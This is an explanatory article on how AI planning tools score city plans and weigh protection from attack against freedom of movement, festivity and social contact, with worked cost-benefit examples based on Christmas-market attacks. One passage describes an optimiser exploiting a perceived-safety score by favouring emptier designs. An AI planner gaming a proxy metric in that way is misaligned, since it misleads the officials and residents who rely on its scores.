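# How AI city planners should weigh protection from attack against everyday freedom

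## What AI planners do and what they are asked to trade

City planners decide what a city builds, how people get through it and what they can do in its streets and squares. AI systems now do part of that work. An AI planner is any AI system that proposes, scores or revises plans for streets, buildings, infrastructure or public events, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The term includes both an image generator at a public exhibition and software that changes traffic lights without human approval.

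Plans that protect people from attack can also restrict their movement. A row of steel posts that can stop a lorry driven at a crowd may also slow the crowd, and a wall that can keep out attackers also keeps out the neighbours. Planners faced this conflict long before they had computers. With AI, they have to state the gain and the loss explicitly, because software can compare two plans only when these are in a comparable form, usually numbers.

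### Kinds of AI planner, and who decides

England has one of the best-documented deployments. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is funding PlanAssist, a tool for the council officers who assess householder applications such as extensions, conservatories and roof alterations. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British firm Faculty are building it under an £8.2 million contract, according to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026). MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) says the tool sorts incoming applications, finds the policies and precedents relevant to each, and flags site constraints. It then helps prepare an initial assessment, which a qualified officer must review before any decision, as Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) explains. Barnet, Camden and Dorset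 began testing in May 2026. By November the programme covered 15 councils, and the government hopes to offer the tool to every council in England, on a voluntary basis, by the end of 2027.

*Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that PlanAssist cut assessment times for householder applications by up to 58%. That figure measures officers' working time on the assessment and excludes much of the wait between submission and decision, which also depends on consultation, revised drawings and final sign-off.

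PlanAssist therefore scores plans that somebody else has drawn, and it advises. MHCLG is explicit that the officer still balances the competing considerations, but in practice an adviser has a good deal of power over which considerations the officer thinks about. Urbanist Architecture warns that an officer can correct a misquoted policy once someone notices it, but a report that omits a constraint may still look complete. If a draft assessment for a public square lists the risk of a vehicle attack but omits the detour that a barrier would impose on people walking to work, it tilts the decision towards the barrier before the officer reads it.

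Several smaller AI tools support planning in England. Extract turns old planning documents into usable data, and MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that about two thirds of cases needed only minor edits, with officers reviewing all the output. City AM's *Councils turn to AI to boost housebuilding* reports that Milton Keynes uses AI to validate the documents applicants submit, which the council estimates saves around eight days per application. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot for analysing public comments on local plans. The London Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) reports that an Assembly committee was still investigating AI in the capital's planning in November 2026.

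Other tools assess streets as they already are. Singapore's *"AI for Cities" Exhibition Highlights* (2026) describes a research project at the Singapore-ETH Centre in which older people wear sensors as they walk while a robotic platform scans the surfaces under them. AI models then estimate each person's risk of falling and map the places where walking becomes difficult, and planners can use or ignore the map. Singapore's planners also work with more conventional models. The Centre for Liveable Cities' *Shaping Our City's Future* mentions accessibility analytics for neighbourhoods where residents can reach essential services within ten minutes, and its *Urban Environmental Modelling for Sustainable Town Design* describes a simulator that runs on detailed 3D models of the city. Whether these count as AI is debatable, but an AI planner could use either of them. *Are AI-driven cities optimizing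 for the wrong outcomes?* (Vlasova, Gonzalez Jimenez and Haidar, 2026) explains that planners in Barcelona and Madrid use digital twins, which are computer models of a working city, to test a change to traffic or pollution before making it; as with the other tools, people make the final choice.

The public has mainly encountered layout-generating tools as image generators. Singapore's national planning body, the Urban Redevelopment Authority, deployed one called Dream Lab at the exhibition of its 2025 draft master plan. Visitors described what they wanted on a future development site and the software drew it. They made close to 50,000 images across 16 sites, according to *Insights from public feedback received during DMP2025 exhibition* (2025) by the authority, which treated the images as feedback. *Generative AI for Urban Planning and Design* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the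 field, found that generative AI could draft text and design images and simple 3D models, but could not yet produce a comprehensive, rule-compliant plan or layout by itself. General-purpose models have been improving quickly, so these limits may not last. For now, systems that generate whole land-use layouts remain in research.

Agents that draft and revise plans are also mostly a future possibility. An agent is a program that breaks a task into steps, uses other software to carry them out and revises its output based on the results. *Urban Planning in the Age of Agentic AI* (Liu, Zhe and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents might work for a city. A lead agent divides the brief into parts such as land use, mobility and infrastructure. Specialist agents work on each part with the simulators and zoning tools that human planners already trust. Another agent merges the results, resolves conflicts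 between them and shows where meeting one aim means giving up some of another. A last agent turns the candidate plans into maps, tables and plain text. The paper's worked example is flood defence, where protecting property, moving people out of danger and staying within budget can conflict. The merging agent would weigh protection from attack against other aims in the same way, and a planner who saw only the merged result could miss how the agents had settled the conflict.

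Singapore's Urban Redevelopment Authority is building something of this sort. Its job advertisement *Systems Analyst (AI Engineer)*, which closed in April 2026, asks for someone to build multi-agent workflows for planning "with planners in the loop", and its *AI Engineering Intern* advertisement refers to a "PLAN AI Team". The advertisements are evidence that such tools are being developed, but not that planners are using them.

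Software most plainly makes decisions in traffic control. Traffic lights in some cities now adjust to changing flows in real time, without an official approving each change. Vlasova and colleagues also cite AI control of traffic in Dubai, and sensor-based traffic systems in Barcelona that cut travel times by up to 30%. People still choose the goal of such a system, but they do so in advance. Once an engineer has set the lights to minimise delay to vehicles, nobody considers the pedestrians waiting at each junction. Other traffic tools only identify problems. In a Singapore trial, cameras on patrol vehicles recognised the main kinds of unsafe parking with over 95% accuracy, and the follow-up was left to people.

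In the best-known case, software for public events has so far only advised people. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, France passed a law that let police and transport operators test programs that search camera footage for signs of danger such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. The programs alerted an operator, and the law left the response to people.

None of these systems chooses whether to wall off a square. The English tool handles conservatories, and the agents that could take on a whole district are still in development. Cities therefore have some time to work out how to make such a choice before they hand any part of it to software.

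### Collective security and everyday freedom

Collective security here means the protection of a city's people as a group from deliberate attack. (Diplomats use the term differently, for treaties in which states promise to defend one another.) If a barrier at a market leads an attacker to choose the railway station instead, collective security has not risen, because the market is safer but the city's people as a group are not. The definition also excludes the feeling of safety, since residents may feel safe behind a wall that would stop nobody, or nervous beside a barrier that would stop a lorry.

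Everyday freedom is the ability to move about, gather, celebrate and meet others without barriers, checks or long detours. Protective measures can damage it in different ways, so it helps to consider mobility, festivity and social contact separately.

Mobility is getting from one place to another, and its losses show up as extra travel time, which software measures well. But an average can hide much larger losses for some people. A gate that costs most people a few seconds may be impassable for someone in a wheelchair, and the Singapore walking project exists because slopes and crowded pavements that younger people barely notice can be obstacles to older ones. Amsterdam has tried to address this with a route planner for people with impaired mobility. Vlasova and colleagues report that the city designed it with citizen councils that included disability advocates, so that it would not simply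 find the fastest path for a "standard" user.

Festivity is gathering and celebrating in public, at markets, parades, concerts and street parties. A security measure can make an event smaller, more expensive to run or less inviting, and if costs rise far enough, the organisers may stop holding it. Attendance figures reflect some of this, but not whether people enjoyed themselves less after queuing for a bag search.

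Social contact means meeting people from outside one's own household and circle, often without planning to. Neighbours use the same bakery, or their children play in the same playground. A barrier between two districts can end such meetings without anyone complaining, because people don't notice the friendships they never had a chance to form. This loss is the hardest of these to measure, so an AI planner is most likely to leave it out of its calculations. Vlasova and colleagues make the general point that such systems optimise measurable outcomes. How well a scoring formula can account for other outcomes depends on what its designers find to measure.

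Security and freedom sometimes increase or decrease together. People avoid a market they believe is dangerous, so a barrier that reassures them could make the market livelier even though it slows them down. A plan may also reduce both security and freedom, for instance if a narrow gate creates a dense queue that is itself an easy target. An AI planner will miss such cases if it assumes that each gain in security requires giving up a fixed amount of freedom.

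### Why attack is a different problem from crime

Much of the evidence on walls, gates and street design concerns burglary, robbery and vandalism. A design that reduces burglary may not also protect against attack.

Attacks are rare, which makes it very hard to learn from experience whether a protective measure works. If a new gate halved burglaries in a district that has 200 a year, researchers could detect the drop within twelve months, because it would be far larger than the ordinary variation from year to year (roughly 14 either way, if burglaries occur independently). But if a hundred squares each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack in any year, together they would suffer one attack a century on average. A barrier that halved the risk would make it one every two centuries, and no city can wait long enough to see the difference. These numbers are invented, but real planners face the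 same difficulty, so they have to estimate the benefit from engineering tests, attacks elsewhere and expert judgement.

Burglars and attackers also differ in motive. A burglar generally wants goods, little effort and a clean escape, so witnesses deter him. Someone who sets out to kill strangers for a cause may want an audience and may not expect to get away. A crowded square attracts such a person because many people are watching, which is also why others might feel safe from pickpockets there. A design that fills a street with passers-by could therefore reduce theft while increasing the number of people an attacker could reach. Some attackers do look for an escape route, but an AI planner still cannot assume that a street feature that reduces one threat will also reduce the other.

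Offenders of all kinds adapt to obstacles. Displacement is the movement of crime or attacks from a protected target to another place, time or method. When burglars move one street over, that street's police figures will tend to show it. An attacker may prepare for months for a single act, inspect several targets and pick the least protected, or use a knife instead of a lorry. The displaced attack might happen in another city, where nobody would connect it with the barrier that caused the change of plan.

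Some violence falls between ordinary crime and a planned massacre. Where hostile communities live side by side, stone-throwing and assaults across the boundary can be both deliberate attacks on a group and frequent enough to measure. Evidence from such places is more relevant to collective security than burglary figures are, but it is still of little use for understanding a single planned massacre.

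### A square, a market and three plans

This invented example uses illustrative figures to make the conflict between protection and freedom concrete enough to calculate. A city square holds a winter market that draws 500,000 visits a year. The square also lies between two neighbourhoods, and people cross it 8,000 times a day. The city is worried about an attack and is considering three plans.

| Plan | What the city builds | Added time |
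|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing; the square stays open | None |
| B | Removable vehicle barriers during the market season | 2 minutes for each market visit |
| C | A permanent wall with controlled gates | 6 minutes for each crossing |

Plan B mainly affects festivity. It causes delays during the market season, after which the barriers go back into storage. Plan C affects mobility and social contact every day of the year. The burden on one person differs between the plans even more than the table shows. Someone who visits the market once a winter loses 2 minutes a year under Plan B, while someone who crosses the square to work and back loses 12 minutes each working day under Plan C.

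Each kind of AI planner could contribute to this. A generator might draw the barrier line, and a scoring tool could estimate delays from pedestrian counts. An agent might return to Plan C and propose wider gates, while a live control system could open an extra gate when the queue grew long. The council would still have to decide how many minutes of walking it would accept for a given reduction in the chance of deaths, and the table does not give that chance.

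The table also does not record how often people from the two neighbourhoods stop and talk in the square. A sensor could count the crossings in a weekend, but somebody would have to ask people which friendships and customers depend on them.

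## How an AI planner scores a plan

To compare plans, software needs an objective function, a formula that turns each plan into a number. This is usually a weighted sum. The designers choose some measurable qualities, and the formula multiplies the plan's score on each one by a weight and adds up the results. The software searches for plans with a higher total. A quality that the designers left out has no effect on the search, however much residents care about it.

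Two published planners show what designers have chosen to include in the score so far. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward (the objective function) and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards.

### A planner from 2023

In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a program to lay out neighbourhoods of a few square kilometres. Its input is a map represented as a network. Every plot, junction and stretch of road or plot boundary is a point, and a link joins any two that touch. The program also receives each element's type, position and size, and a running total of the land given to each use. It has no data on who lives in the neighbourhood or where they walk.

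In the first stage, the program chooses only where each land use goes. It places the uses in a fixed order, starting with hospitals and schools and ending with open space, and separate rules then shape each plot. In a second stage, the program can turn plot boundaries into roads. For tests on two real districts of Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, the researchers skipped this stage and kept the existing roads and homes, since cities seldom rebuild a street network.

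The reward for the land-use stage is:

Reward = α × Service + Ecology

Service covers five needs: education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment. For each residential zone, the software calculates the share of these needs with a facility within 500 metres, then averages that share over all zones. Ecology is the share of residential land within 300 metres of a park or open space. The designers set the weight α. Roads have a separate reward, which combines density, connectivity and spacing. The program receives no reward until it has finished a stage, so it learns from complete layouts, and it trained on about a million of them in two days.

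The program did very well on its own measures. Zheng and colleagues gave the same task to eight professional planners, and no human plan in either district matched the program on both Service and Ecology. In Dahongmen the program beat the best human planner by 13.6% on Service and 15.4% on Ecology. It needed less than a second per plan, while a person needed 50 to 100 minutes. The researchers then showed 100 trained designers ten pairs of plans, each with one human plan and one by the program, without saying which was which. The designers had no clear preference in most pairs, though they favoured the program's plan by a wide margin in two. Overall, they preferred the program's plans slightly at best, despite its large lead in the scores.

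Changing the weight α and the brief makes a big difference to the scores. With α at 2.0 and extra facilities in the brief, the program produced a neighbourhood that scored 0.71 on Service and 0.60 on Ecology. With α at 0.5 and extra parks in the brief, its neighbourhood scored 0.43 on Service and 0.89 on Ecology. The researchers changed both settings at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the weight.

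The reward does not measure protection from attack, and it leaves out most of everyday freedom. The software measures the 500 metres in a straight line, so a wall between a block of flats and the school behind it would leave Service unchanged, even if children had to walk a kilometre to get round it. Walking 500 metres takes about six minutes, so a 15-minute target allows for some indirect streets, but a long wall could use up that slack without changing the score. The road reward would fall if a wall cut the network in two or created dead ends, but the Beijing tests did not use that reward. Festivity counts only as land for recreation, so a site that stays locked scores the same as one that hosts a weekly market.

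Social contact is not part of the score, and a plan with a higher Service score might even reduce it. Service is a version of the "15-minute city", the idea that residents should be able to reach basic services within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. In a later article, *Urban planning in the era of large language models*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues mention segregation as a potential risk of that idea. People with a clinic and shops nearby have less reason to visit the next district. The 2023 paper lists segregation and public rights of way among the issues that real planning would have to consider.

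### Intelli-Planner

*Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Wang and Sun, 2026) adds a language model to the same basic method. The user describes the neighbourhood in ordinary words, such as plenty of greenery and little commerce, and supplies figures on the ages and spending of the people who live and work there. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, turns this into targets such as two large hospitals and 15% parkland. The program then decides what to build on each plot in turn, using the plot's size, shape and location, the mix of uses nearby and the totals for the whole area. The language model suggests up to three uses for each plot, and the software makes those choices more likely. Homes and plot boundaries stay as they are.

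The reward adds five scores with equal weights:

- Service is again the share of facility types within 500 metres of homes.
- Ecology compares the area of parks and open space with the targets.
- Economy does the same for shops, offices and recreation close to homes.
- Equity falls as the gap widens between the homes nearest to a school or hospital and those farthest away.
- Satisfaction comes from the language model, which rates the plan as a resident, as a developer and as a government department.

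Yong and colleagues tested the system on parts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, each with 34 to 57 plots to fill. In Beijing the total score rose from 2.51 out of 5 for the existing layout to 3.63, a gain of 45%. The gains in Chicago and Madrid were 32% and 27%. These gains look less impressive given that assigning uses at random also beat the existing layout in all three cities. The researchers suggest that layouts from decades ago may not suit current goals. In this test, the language model had only just written those goals. The system beat the best competing software by 1.6% to 5.4%.

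Since a language model supplies a fifth of the reward, the researchers checked its ratings against people's on 50 samples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa was 0.80 with professors of planning and 0.82 with ordinary residents, and the ratings matched exactly in 84% and 86% of cases, respectively. That is high agreement for such a subjective matter, but the researchers call the check preliminary. They also describe asking people whether they endorsed the reasoning behind the model's statements. Someone who reads a plausible argument for "good" may accept that rating, even though they might have chosen "average" without seeing the argument.

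The simulated resident was also told to judge only whether the proportions of the different land uses met daily needs and allowed a comfortable life, so a wall was unlikely to come up. A later section covers other problems with voting by simulated residents. Otherwise, Intelli-Planner has much the same gaps as the 2023 program. It measures distance in straight lines and has no term for events, meetings between neighbours or protection from attack.

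### Putting weights on the square

To use a planner like these on the market square from the previous section, a city would have to add the missing qualities and choose their weights. Suppose it scores the three plans from 0 to 1 as follows. Both the plans and the scores are invented.

| Plan | Security | Mobility | Festivity | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open square | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
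| B: seasonal barriers | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| C: permanent wall | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Let w be the weight on security, and let the three freedoms share the rest equally:

Score = w × security + (1 − w) × (mobility + festivity + contact) ÷ 3

The three freedoms average 1.00 for Plan A (the open square), 0.93 for Plan B (the barriers) and 0.53 for Plan C (the wall). Plan A scores highest when w is below 0.21, because it takes away no freedom. Plan B scores highest when w is between 0.21 and 0.89, and Plan C when w is above 0.89. A system that scored security alone would have w = 1 and would pick the wall, which provides 0.05 more security than the barriers but lowers the freedom average from 0.93 to 0.53.

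Plan B wins over a wide range of weights, but the exact weight still matters. Giving all four qualities equal weight, as Intelli-Planner does with its five, puts w at 0.25, just above the first tie. Plan B then scores 0.888 and Plan A 0.875. If Plan B's festivity score were 0.84 instead of 0.90, Plan A would win.

The result also depends on which plans are included. Without Plan B, the wall scores higher than the open square at any w above 0.61. A planner that leaves out removable barriers would therefore recommend the wall at some weights where it would otherwise recommend the barriers.

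Leaving out a quality can matter even more. Suppose an agent improves Plan C by widening the gates. Mobility and festivity both rise to 0.90, but contact stays at 0.40 because the neighbours still don't meet. With all three freedoms in the formula, the wall now wins above w = 0.80. If the designers drop contact because nobody has measured it, the same wall wins above w = 0.33.

A weighted sum makes it hard to see how much freedom is being traded for security. At w = 0.5 each freedom has a weight of one sixth, so a gain of 0.01 in security offsets a loss of 0.03 in contact. Few councillors who agreed to treat security and freedom "equally" would recognise that trade as what they had approved. The sum also sets no minimum for any freedom, so at the same weights a rise of 0.34 in security would justify reducing contact from 1 to zero.

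In Intelli-Planner's Beijing results, a competing system that relied on language models alone scored 0.84 on service, against Intelli-Planner's 0.49. Intelli-Planner still had the higher total because it did much better on parks and somewhat better on commerce and satisfaction. A resident with no clinic nearby might prefer the competing system's plan, and the total alone would not show why.

### Hard constraints

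A hard constraint is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its score, and the software rejects any plan that fails. Both planners use hard constraints. Zheng and colleagues' planner blocks unreasonable locations before choosing one, and it discards finished layouts that miss a requirement, such as a minimum of 10,000 square metres for a school. Intelli-Planner allows large hospitals only on large plots. These are practical building rules, but a city could also make a freedom a hard constraint.

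For the square, requiring contact of at least 0.50 rules out the wall at every value of w, including w = 1. This is the main appeal of constraints for anyone who thinks some losses should not be accepted in exchange for gains elsewhere. The city can also set a minimum for security. If it requires at least 0.70 and then chooses the plan with the most freedom, it selects the barriers.

Suppose an official raises the security floor from 0.70 to 0.78, perhaps out of caution. Plan B now fails by 0.03, leaving only Plan C, the wall. The average freedom score drops from 0.93 to 0.53, but the software would return Plan C as the compliant option without showing that loss. If it also leaves out the rejected plans, the official will not learn that a far more open plan missed the floor by only 0.03. With a security floor of 0.78 and a contact floor of 0.50, no plan passes. Somebody then has to relax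 a rule, which means trading one quality against another again.

Constraints also give a plan no credit for exceeding the minimum. If the minimum for contact is 0.50, a plan that raises it to 0.90 gains nothing unless contact is also part of the score. Most practical systems therefore need both constraints and a score. A city can make the trade-offs that constraints hide easier to see by running the search again with each constraint slightly looser and publishing what changed. For the square, this would take a few seconds and would show that the plan included a wall only to meet the last 0.03 of required security.

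### Scoring how safe a street looks

All of this assumes that the city has a security score. Attacks are too rare to base one on directly, so designers may be tempted to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. One proxy, available for nearly every street in a large city, is how safe the street looks in a photograph.

The method goes back to Place Pulse, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed internet users two street images and asked which place looked safer. Its second version also covered qualities such as liveliness and beauty, and collected 1.17 million comparisons of 110,988 images from 56 cities. Researchers trained image-recognition models on the answers and used them to score streets that nobody had rated.

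Multimodal models, which take both images and text, can score streets without the training step. In *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had 50 volunteers compare 1,000 street images from Chengdu, and did the same for Osaka. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to make the same comparisons. The model's scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in the human scores in Chengdu and 45% in Osaka. The volunteers had first read guidelines on what makes a street safe or dangerous, so they may have agreed with one another more than ordinary passers-by would. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) instead uses a single prompt to request scores from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, including safety, liveliness and the condition of the pavement.

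The most careful test of such scores in the field is *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which applied a system for planning walking routes to 654,115 images of Manchester and Huddersfield in northern England. A model first writes a description of each image, and software uses the description to class the view as low, neutral or high in perceived risk. The route planner then counts a metre of neutral street as two metres and a metre of high-risk street as three, and finds the shortest path by these adjusted distances. The descriptions are kept on file, so a resident can read why a street scored badly and dispute the score.

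To check the system's classes, the researchers collected 3,669 ratings of 494 Huddersfield images. The correlation between the classes and the average ratings was 0.262, where 1 would be perfect. Two people rating the same photograph differed by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale. Because of this disagreement, even a perfect system could have reached only about 0.74. The system reached about a third of that, so disagreement between raters explains only part of the weak result.

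Parkinson and colleagues then tried a version that had scored 44% better on the benchmark, a set of 49 rated images from elsewhere. Its correlation with the Huddersfield ratings was 0.250, which was no improvement. A planning department that chose its safety model by benchmark score would have gained nothing by switching to this version, and would have needed local ratings to find that out.

The routes add little distance. On Manchester journeys of 3 to 6 kilometres, a typical detour of 2.7% increased the length of low-risk street by 12.8%, while on journeys under a kilometre the typical route did not change. However, the system itself decides which streets count as "low-risk", and the researchers had not yet compared its labels with people's ratings in Manchester.

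### Whose sense of safety, and safety from what

An average safety score also hides differences between groups. In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,000 people in five countries to compare street images on ten qualities. Of these, "safe" showed the most differences between demographic groups within a country. Men and women rated safety differently across all five countries combined, and in the United States ratings also differed by income and education. The researchers found no such group differences in Santiago or Singapore, so a correction that suits one city may not suit another. A model trained on Place Pulse gave a typical safety score 15% higher than the participants did.

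In Huddersfield, women and girls gave lower safety ratings than other participants to all three of the system's risk classes. If a planner scores a square by its average rating, a design that reassures most men could score well even though many women would still avoid the square after dark. The image-based Huddersfield scores make this problem worse because they do not change with the time of day.

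How safe a place looks is only loosely related to how safe it is. According to *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze* (2026), the first Place Pulse data showed correlations between perceived safety and crime statistics. A body of research examines the mismatch, including *Perception bias* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which set out to measure it. *Revisiting Broken Windows Theory* (2025) estimates separately how features such as abandoned buildings relate to perceived danger and to actual crime, because a feature can affect one more strongly than the other. It also cites surveys in which Americans of both main parties overestimated the rate of violent crime.

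Recorded crime is also an imperfect measure. Parkinson and colleagues point out that police figures undercount violence against women and girls, so a street that women avoid may have no recorded crime and still be unsafe. But even a score that predicted crime perfectly would be little help in judging the risk of deliberate attack, because the crowds that deter a burglar may attract an attacker, and because a photograph cannot show whether a row of planters would stop a lorry.

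Perceived safety belongs on the freedom side of the formula. Fear makes people change their routes or stay at home, which reduces their mobility whatever the real danger. Counting perceived safety under security would give a plan credit for protection it may not provide.

### How a safety score can empty a street

An optimiser looks for whatever raises its score, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Static to Dynamic* that removing the people and traffic from a scene sometimes raises perceived safety. They used an image generator to erase all pedestrians and vehicles from 720 street images of Dongguan in southern China. Forty participants, mostly geography students and staff, rated both versions in sessions at least three days apart, without being told that the scenes were the same.

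Perceived safety rose significantly in 82 images and fell in 22. Perceived vibrancy (liveliness) fell in 213 and rose in 10. The evidence on safety is weaker than these counts make it look, because each image had only eight raters and the researchers used a lenient threshold at which about 72 of the 720 images would show a "significant" change by chance. But chance would produce about as many rises as falls, and rises in safety outnumbered falls by nearly four to one. The average safety rating rose only from 2.79 to 2.89 on a five-point scale, while vibrancy dropped from 2.93 to 2.56. Wei and colleagues suggest that clearer sightlines made some scenes look more predictable. Because they erased people and vehicles together, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from removing the people.

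A planner that generates hundreds of designs for a square and keeps the one with the highest safety score could exploit even a small effect like this. Designs with fewer benches and stalls would produce emptier pictures, and if those scored slightly better, the search would favour them, so the planner could empty the square without banning anyone. Adding vibrancy to the formula helps a good deal. On the Dongguan averages, erasing people and traffic raises safety by 0.10 and lowers vibrancy by 0.37. The emptied street therefore wins if the formula includes only safety, but in a weighted sum of the two it wins only if safety has more than 79% of the weight.

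Route planning could empty streets more directly. Parkinson and colleagues warn that a popular safety router would send walkers away from streets with poor scores. With fewer witnesses, those streets could feel less safe and perhaps be less safe, and the next scores could then divert still more people. Their study covers a single point in time, so it could not detect such a loop. They recommend using the scores to find streets that need improvement as well as to help individuals avoid them.

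## How much attack risk a protective measure removes

The last section used invented security scores for the market square, and photographs of the street cannot supply real ones. A city can do better by estimating how much harm from attack a measure would prevent in an average year. The standard estimate multiplies three numbers:

Yearly benefit = p × L × r

A protective measure is worth having if its expected yearly benefit, p × L × r, exceeds its yearly cost, C. Here p is the chance of a successful attack in a given year if the city builds nothing, L is the monetary loss from one such attack, and r is the share of the risk that the measure removes. A barrier can remove risk by making an attack less likely to succeed or less deadly.

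The trouble is p, which nobody knows for a particular square. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, get around this by working backwards. They set the benefit equal to the cost and solve for the rate of attacks. For a single site, that gives:

Break-even probability = C ÷ (L × r)

Officials then only have to decide whether p could plausibly be higher than the break-even figure, which is often much easier than estimating p exactly.

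Mueller and Stewart applied this to the United States, where yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11). They assumed that the extra money halved the risk, and they estimated the loss from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing at about $500 million. The spending would then break even only if the country would otherwise suffer 300 attacks the size of the Boston bombing every year, or three on the scale of 9/11 every four years. They found both rates implausible. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget was much easier to justify. If it removes 90% of the risk, it pays for itself by stopping one attack on the scale of 9/11 every 60 years.

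### What a death counts for

Economists use the value of a statistical life to include deaths in L. Suppose 100,000 residents would each pay €80 to lower everyone's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay €8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is €8 million. The figure is based on small risks spread over many people, so it isn't the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

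OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* explains the two main ways to measure the value of a statistical life (VSL). Researchers can ask people in a survey what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or they can look at behaviour, such as the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the value at $8.4 million for the European Union and $8.5 million for the United States, in 2022 dollars. New Zealand's transport agency raised its figure from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million in a single update. A change like that could make a barrier worthwhile even if the danger stayed the same.

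At roughly €8 million per death, a loss of €100 million equals about 12 deaths, or fewer deaths plus many injuries and a lot of lost trade. Mueller and Stewart use a similar figure, $100 million, for the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood in Texas, which killed 13 people.

Mueller and Stewart use the ordinary value of a life for deaths from terrorism and add fear and lost business separately. They cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security that suggested doubling the value for these deaths, while the OECD advises against adjusting it for the type of risk. An AI planner should use the ordinary value and add the other harms separately, because a doubled value doesn't show what the extra money is for, and the software may then count fear twice.

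### The three plans again

Suppose an attack on the market square would cost €100 million. The seasonal barriers (Plan B) cost €0.5 million a year and remove half the risk, and the permanent wall (Plan C) costs €1 million and removes 60%.

| Choice | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers instead of an open square | €0.5 million | 50% | 1% a year |
| Wall instead of an open square | €1 million | 60% | 1.7% a year |
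| Wall instead of barriers | €0.5 million more | 10 points more | 5% a year |

Software that only compares each plan with doing nothing would leave out the last row, and could recommend the wall when the barriers are the better buy. If the yearly chance of an attack were 2%, for example, the wall would seem better than the open square because it would prevent €1.2 million of expected loss for €1 million. But the barriers would prevent €1 million for half the price. All three thresholds would also rise if the city counted the time people lose in queues and detours, and a later section estimates the cost of that time.

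### A base rate from Germany's Christmas markets

Germany's Christmas markets provide a check on whether 1% a year is plausible. There are more than 3,000 of them, according to *Tausende Weihnachtsmärkte* (Knauth, 2026). In the ten seasons from 2016 to 2025, two suffered mass-casualty attacks: Berlin in 2016, where 12 people died, and Magdeburg in 2024, where six did. A Reuters (2026) list of vehicle-ramming incidents in Germany supports this count, since only those two of its nine incidents from December 2016 to July 2026 were at Christmas markets.

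There were two attacks in about 30,000 market-seasons, so the average risk is 1 in 15,000 per market per year, or 0.007%. Plan B would break even only if the risk were 150 times as high, and Plan C only if it were 250 times as high. At the average risk, the barriers would prevent about €3,300 of expected loss a year and cost €500,000 a year. Even if they cost €100,000 a year, they would break even only at 30 times the average risk.

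A rate calculated from only two attacks is very uncertain. If attacks happen independently of one another, the true average could easily be anywhere from about 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 4,000. But even the top of that range is 40 times too low for Plan B.

### Why the average can mislead

A famous Christmas market is probably in more danger than a village one, since attackers choose their targets. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sicherheit auf Weihnachtsmärkten* (2026) quotes Germany's domestic intelligence service, which considers Christmas events a suitable target for Islamists because they symbolise Christian values and Western culture. This reasoning applies more strongly to more symbolic places.

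It can only change the result so much, though. Germany has had about one market attack every five years. If every attack fell on the same 20 markets, each would face a risk of 1% a year, which is Plan B's threshold. To reach Plan C's threshold, all the attacks would have to fall on the same 12 markets. So expensive barriers might be worth their cost at a handful of very prominent sites, if anyone could identify those sites in advance. Someone listing the 20 most likely targets in 2023 could easily have left out Magdeburg. Mueller, in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, goes further and argues that terrorists' choice of target is close to random.

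The German record also comes from years when markets were adding protection. Knauth reports that organisers strengthened their defences considerably after 2016. The formula uses the risk without the barrier, which is higher than the observed rate if existing defences have stopped or discouraged some attacks. If they prevented half, the unprotected rate would be 1 in 7,500. If they prevented 95%, as Mueller and Stewart assume for all American measures combined, it would be 1 in 750. It would reach 1% only if the defences had prevented 149 of every 150 attacks.

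A count of completed attacks also omits the plots that police stopped. In December 2025 police detained a man over suspected plans to attack the Magdeburg market, and in November 2026 they closed the market in Trier and detained a student who had posted threatening material online. Students raised the alarm in Trier, according to *Students raised alarm over Jordanian* (Tahir, 2026). These cases show that more people consider attacks than carry them out, but they are weak evidence for barriers, because as long as police keep catching most plotters, a barrier only has to stop the ones they miss, and the base rate already includes their attacks.

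Losses from terrorism have a fat tail, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total harm. Mueller and Stewart put the loss from 9/11 at $200 billion, 2,000 times their figure for Fort Hood. A short record will usually miss such events and make the average loss look too small. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost €100 million each and the other costs €10 billion. The average is then about €200 million, which halves Plan B's break-even probability to 0.5%. Yet a record of two attacks has a 98% chance of containing no extreme one. The size of the crowd in a single square limits the number of deaths but not the economic and political consequences.

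Officials can also make the opposite mistake. Mueller and Stewart accuse them of focusing on worst cases and adding probabilities when they should multiply them, in an abstract that Schneier (2011) reproduces in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*.

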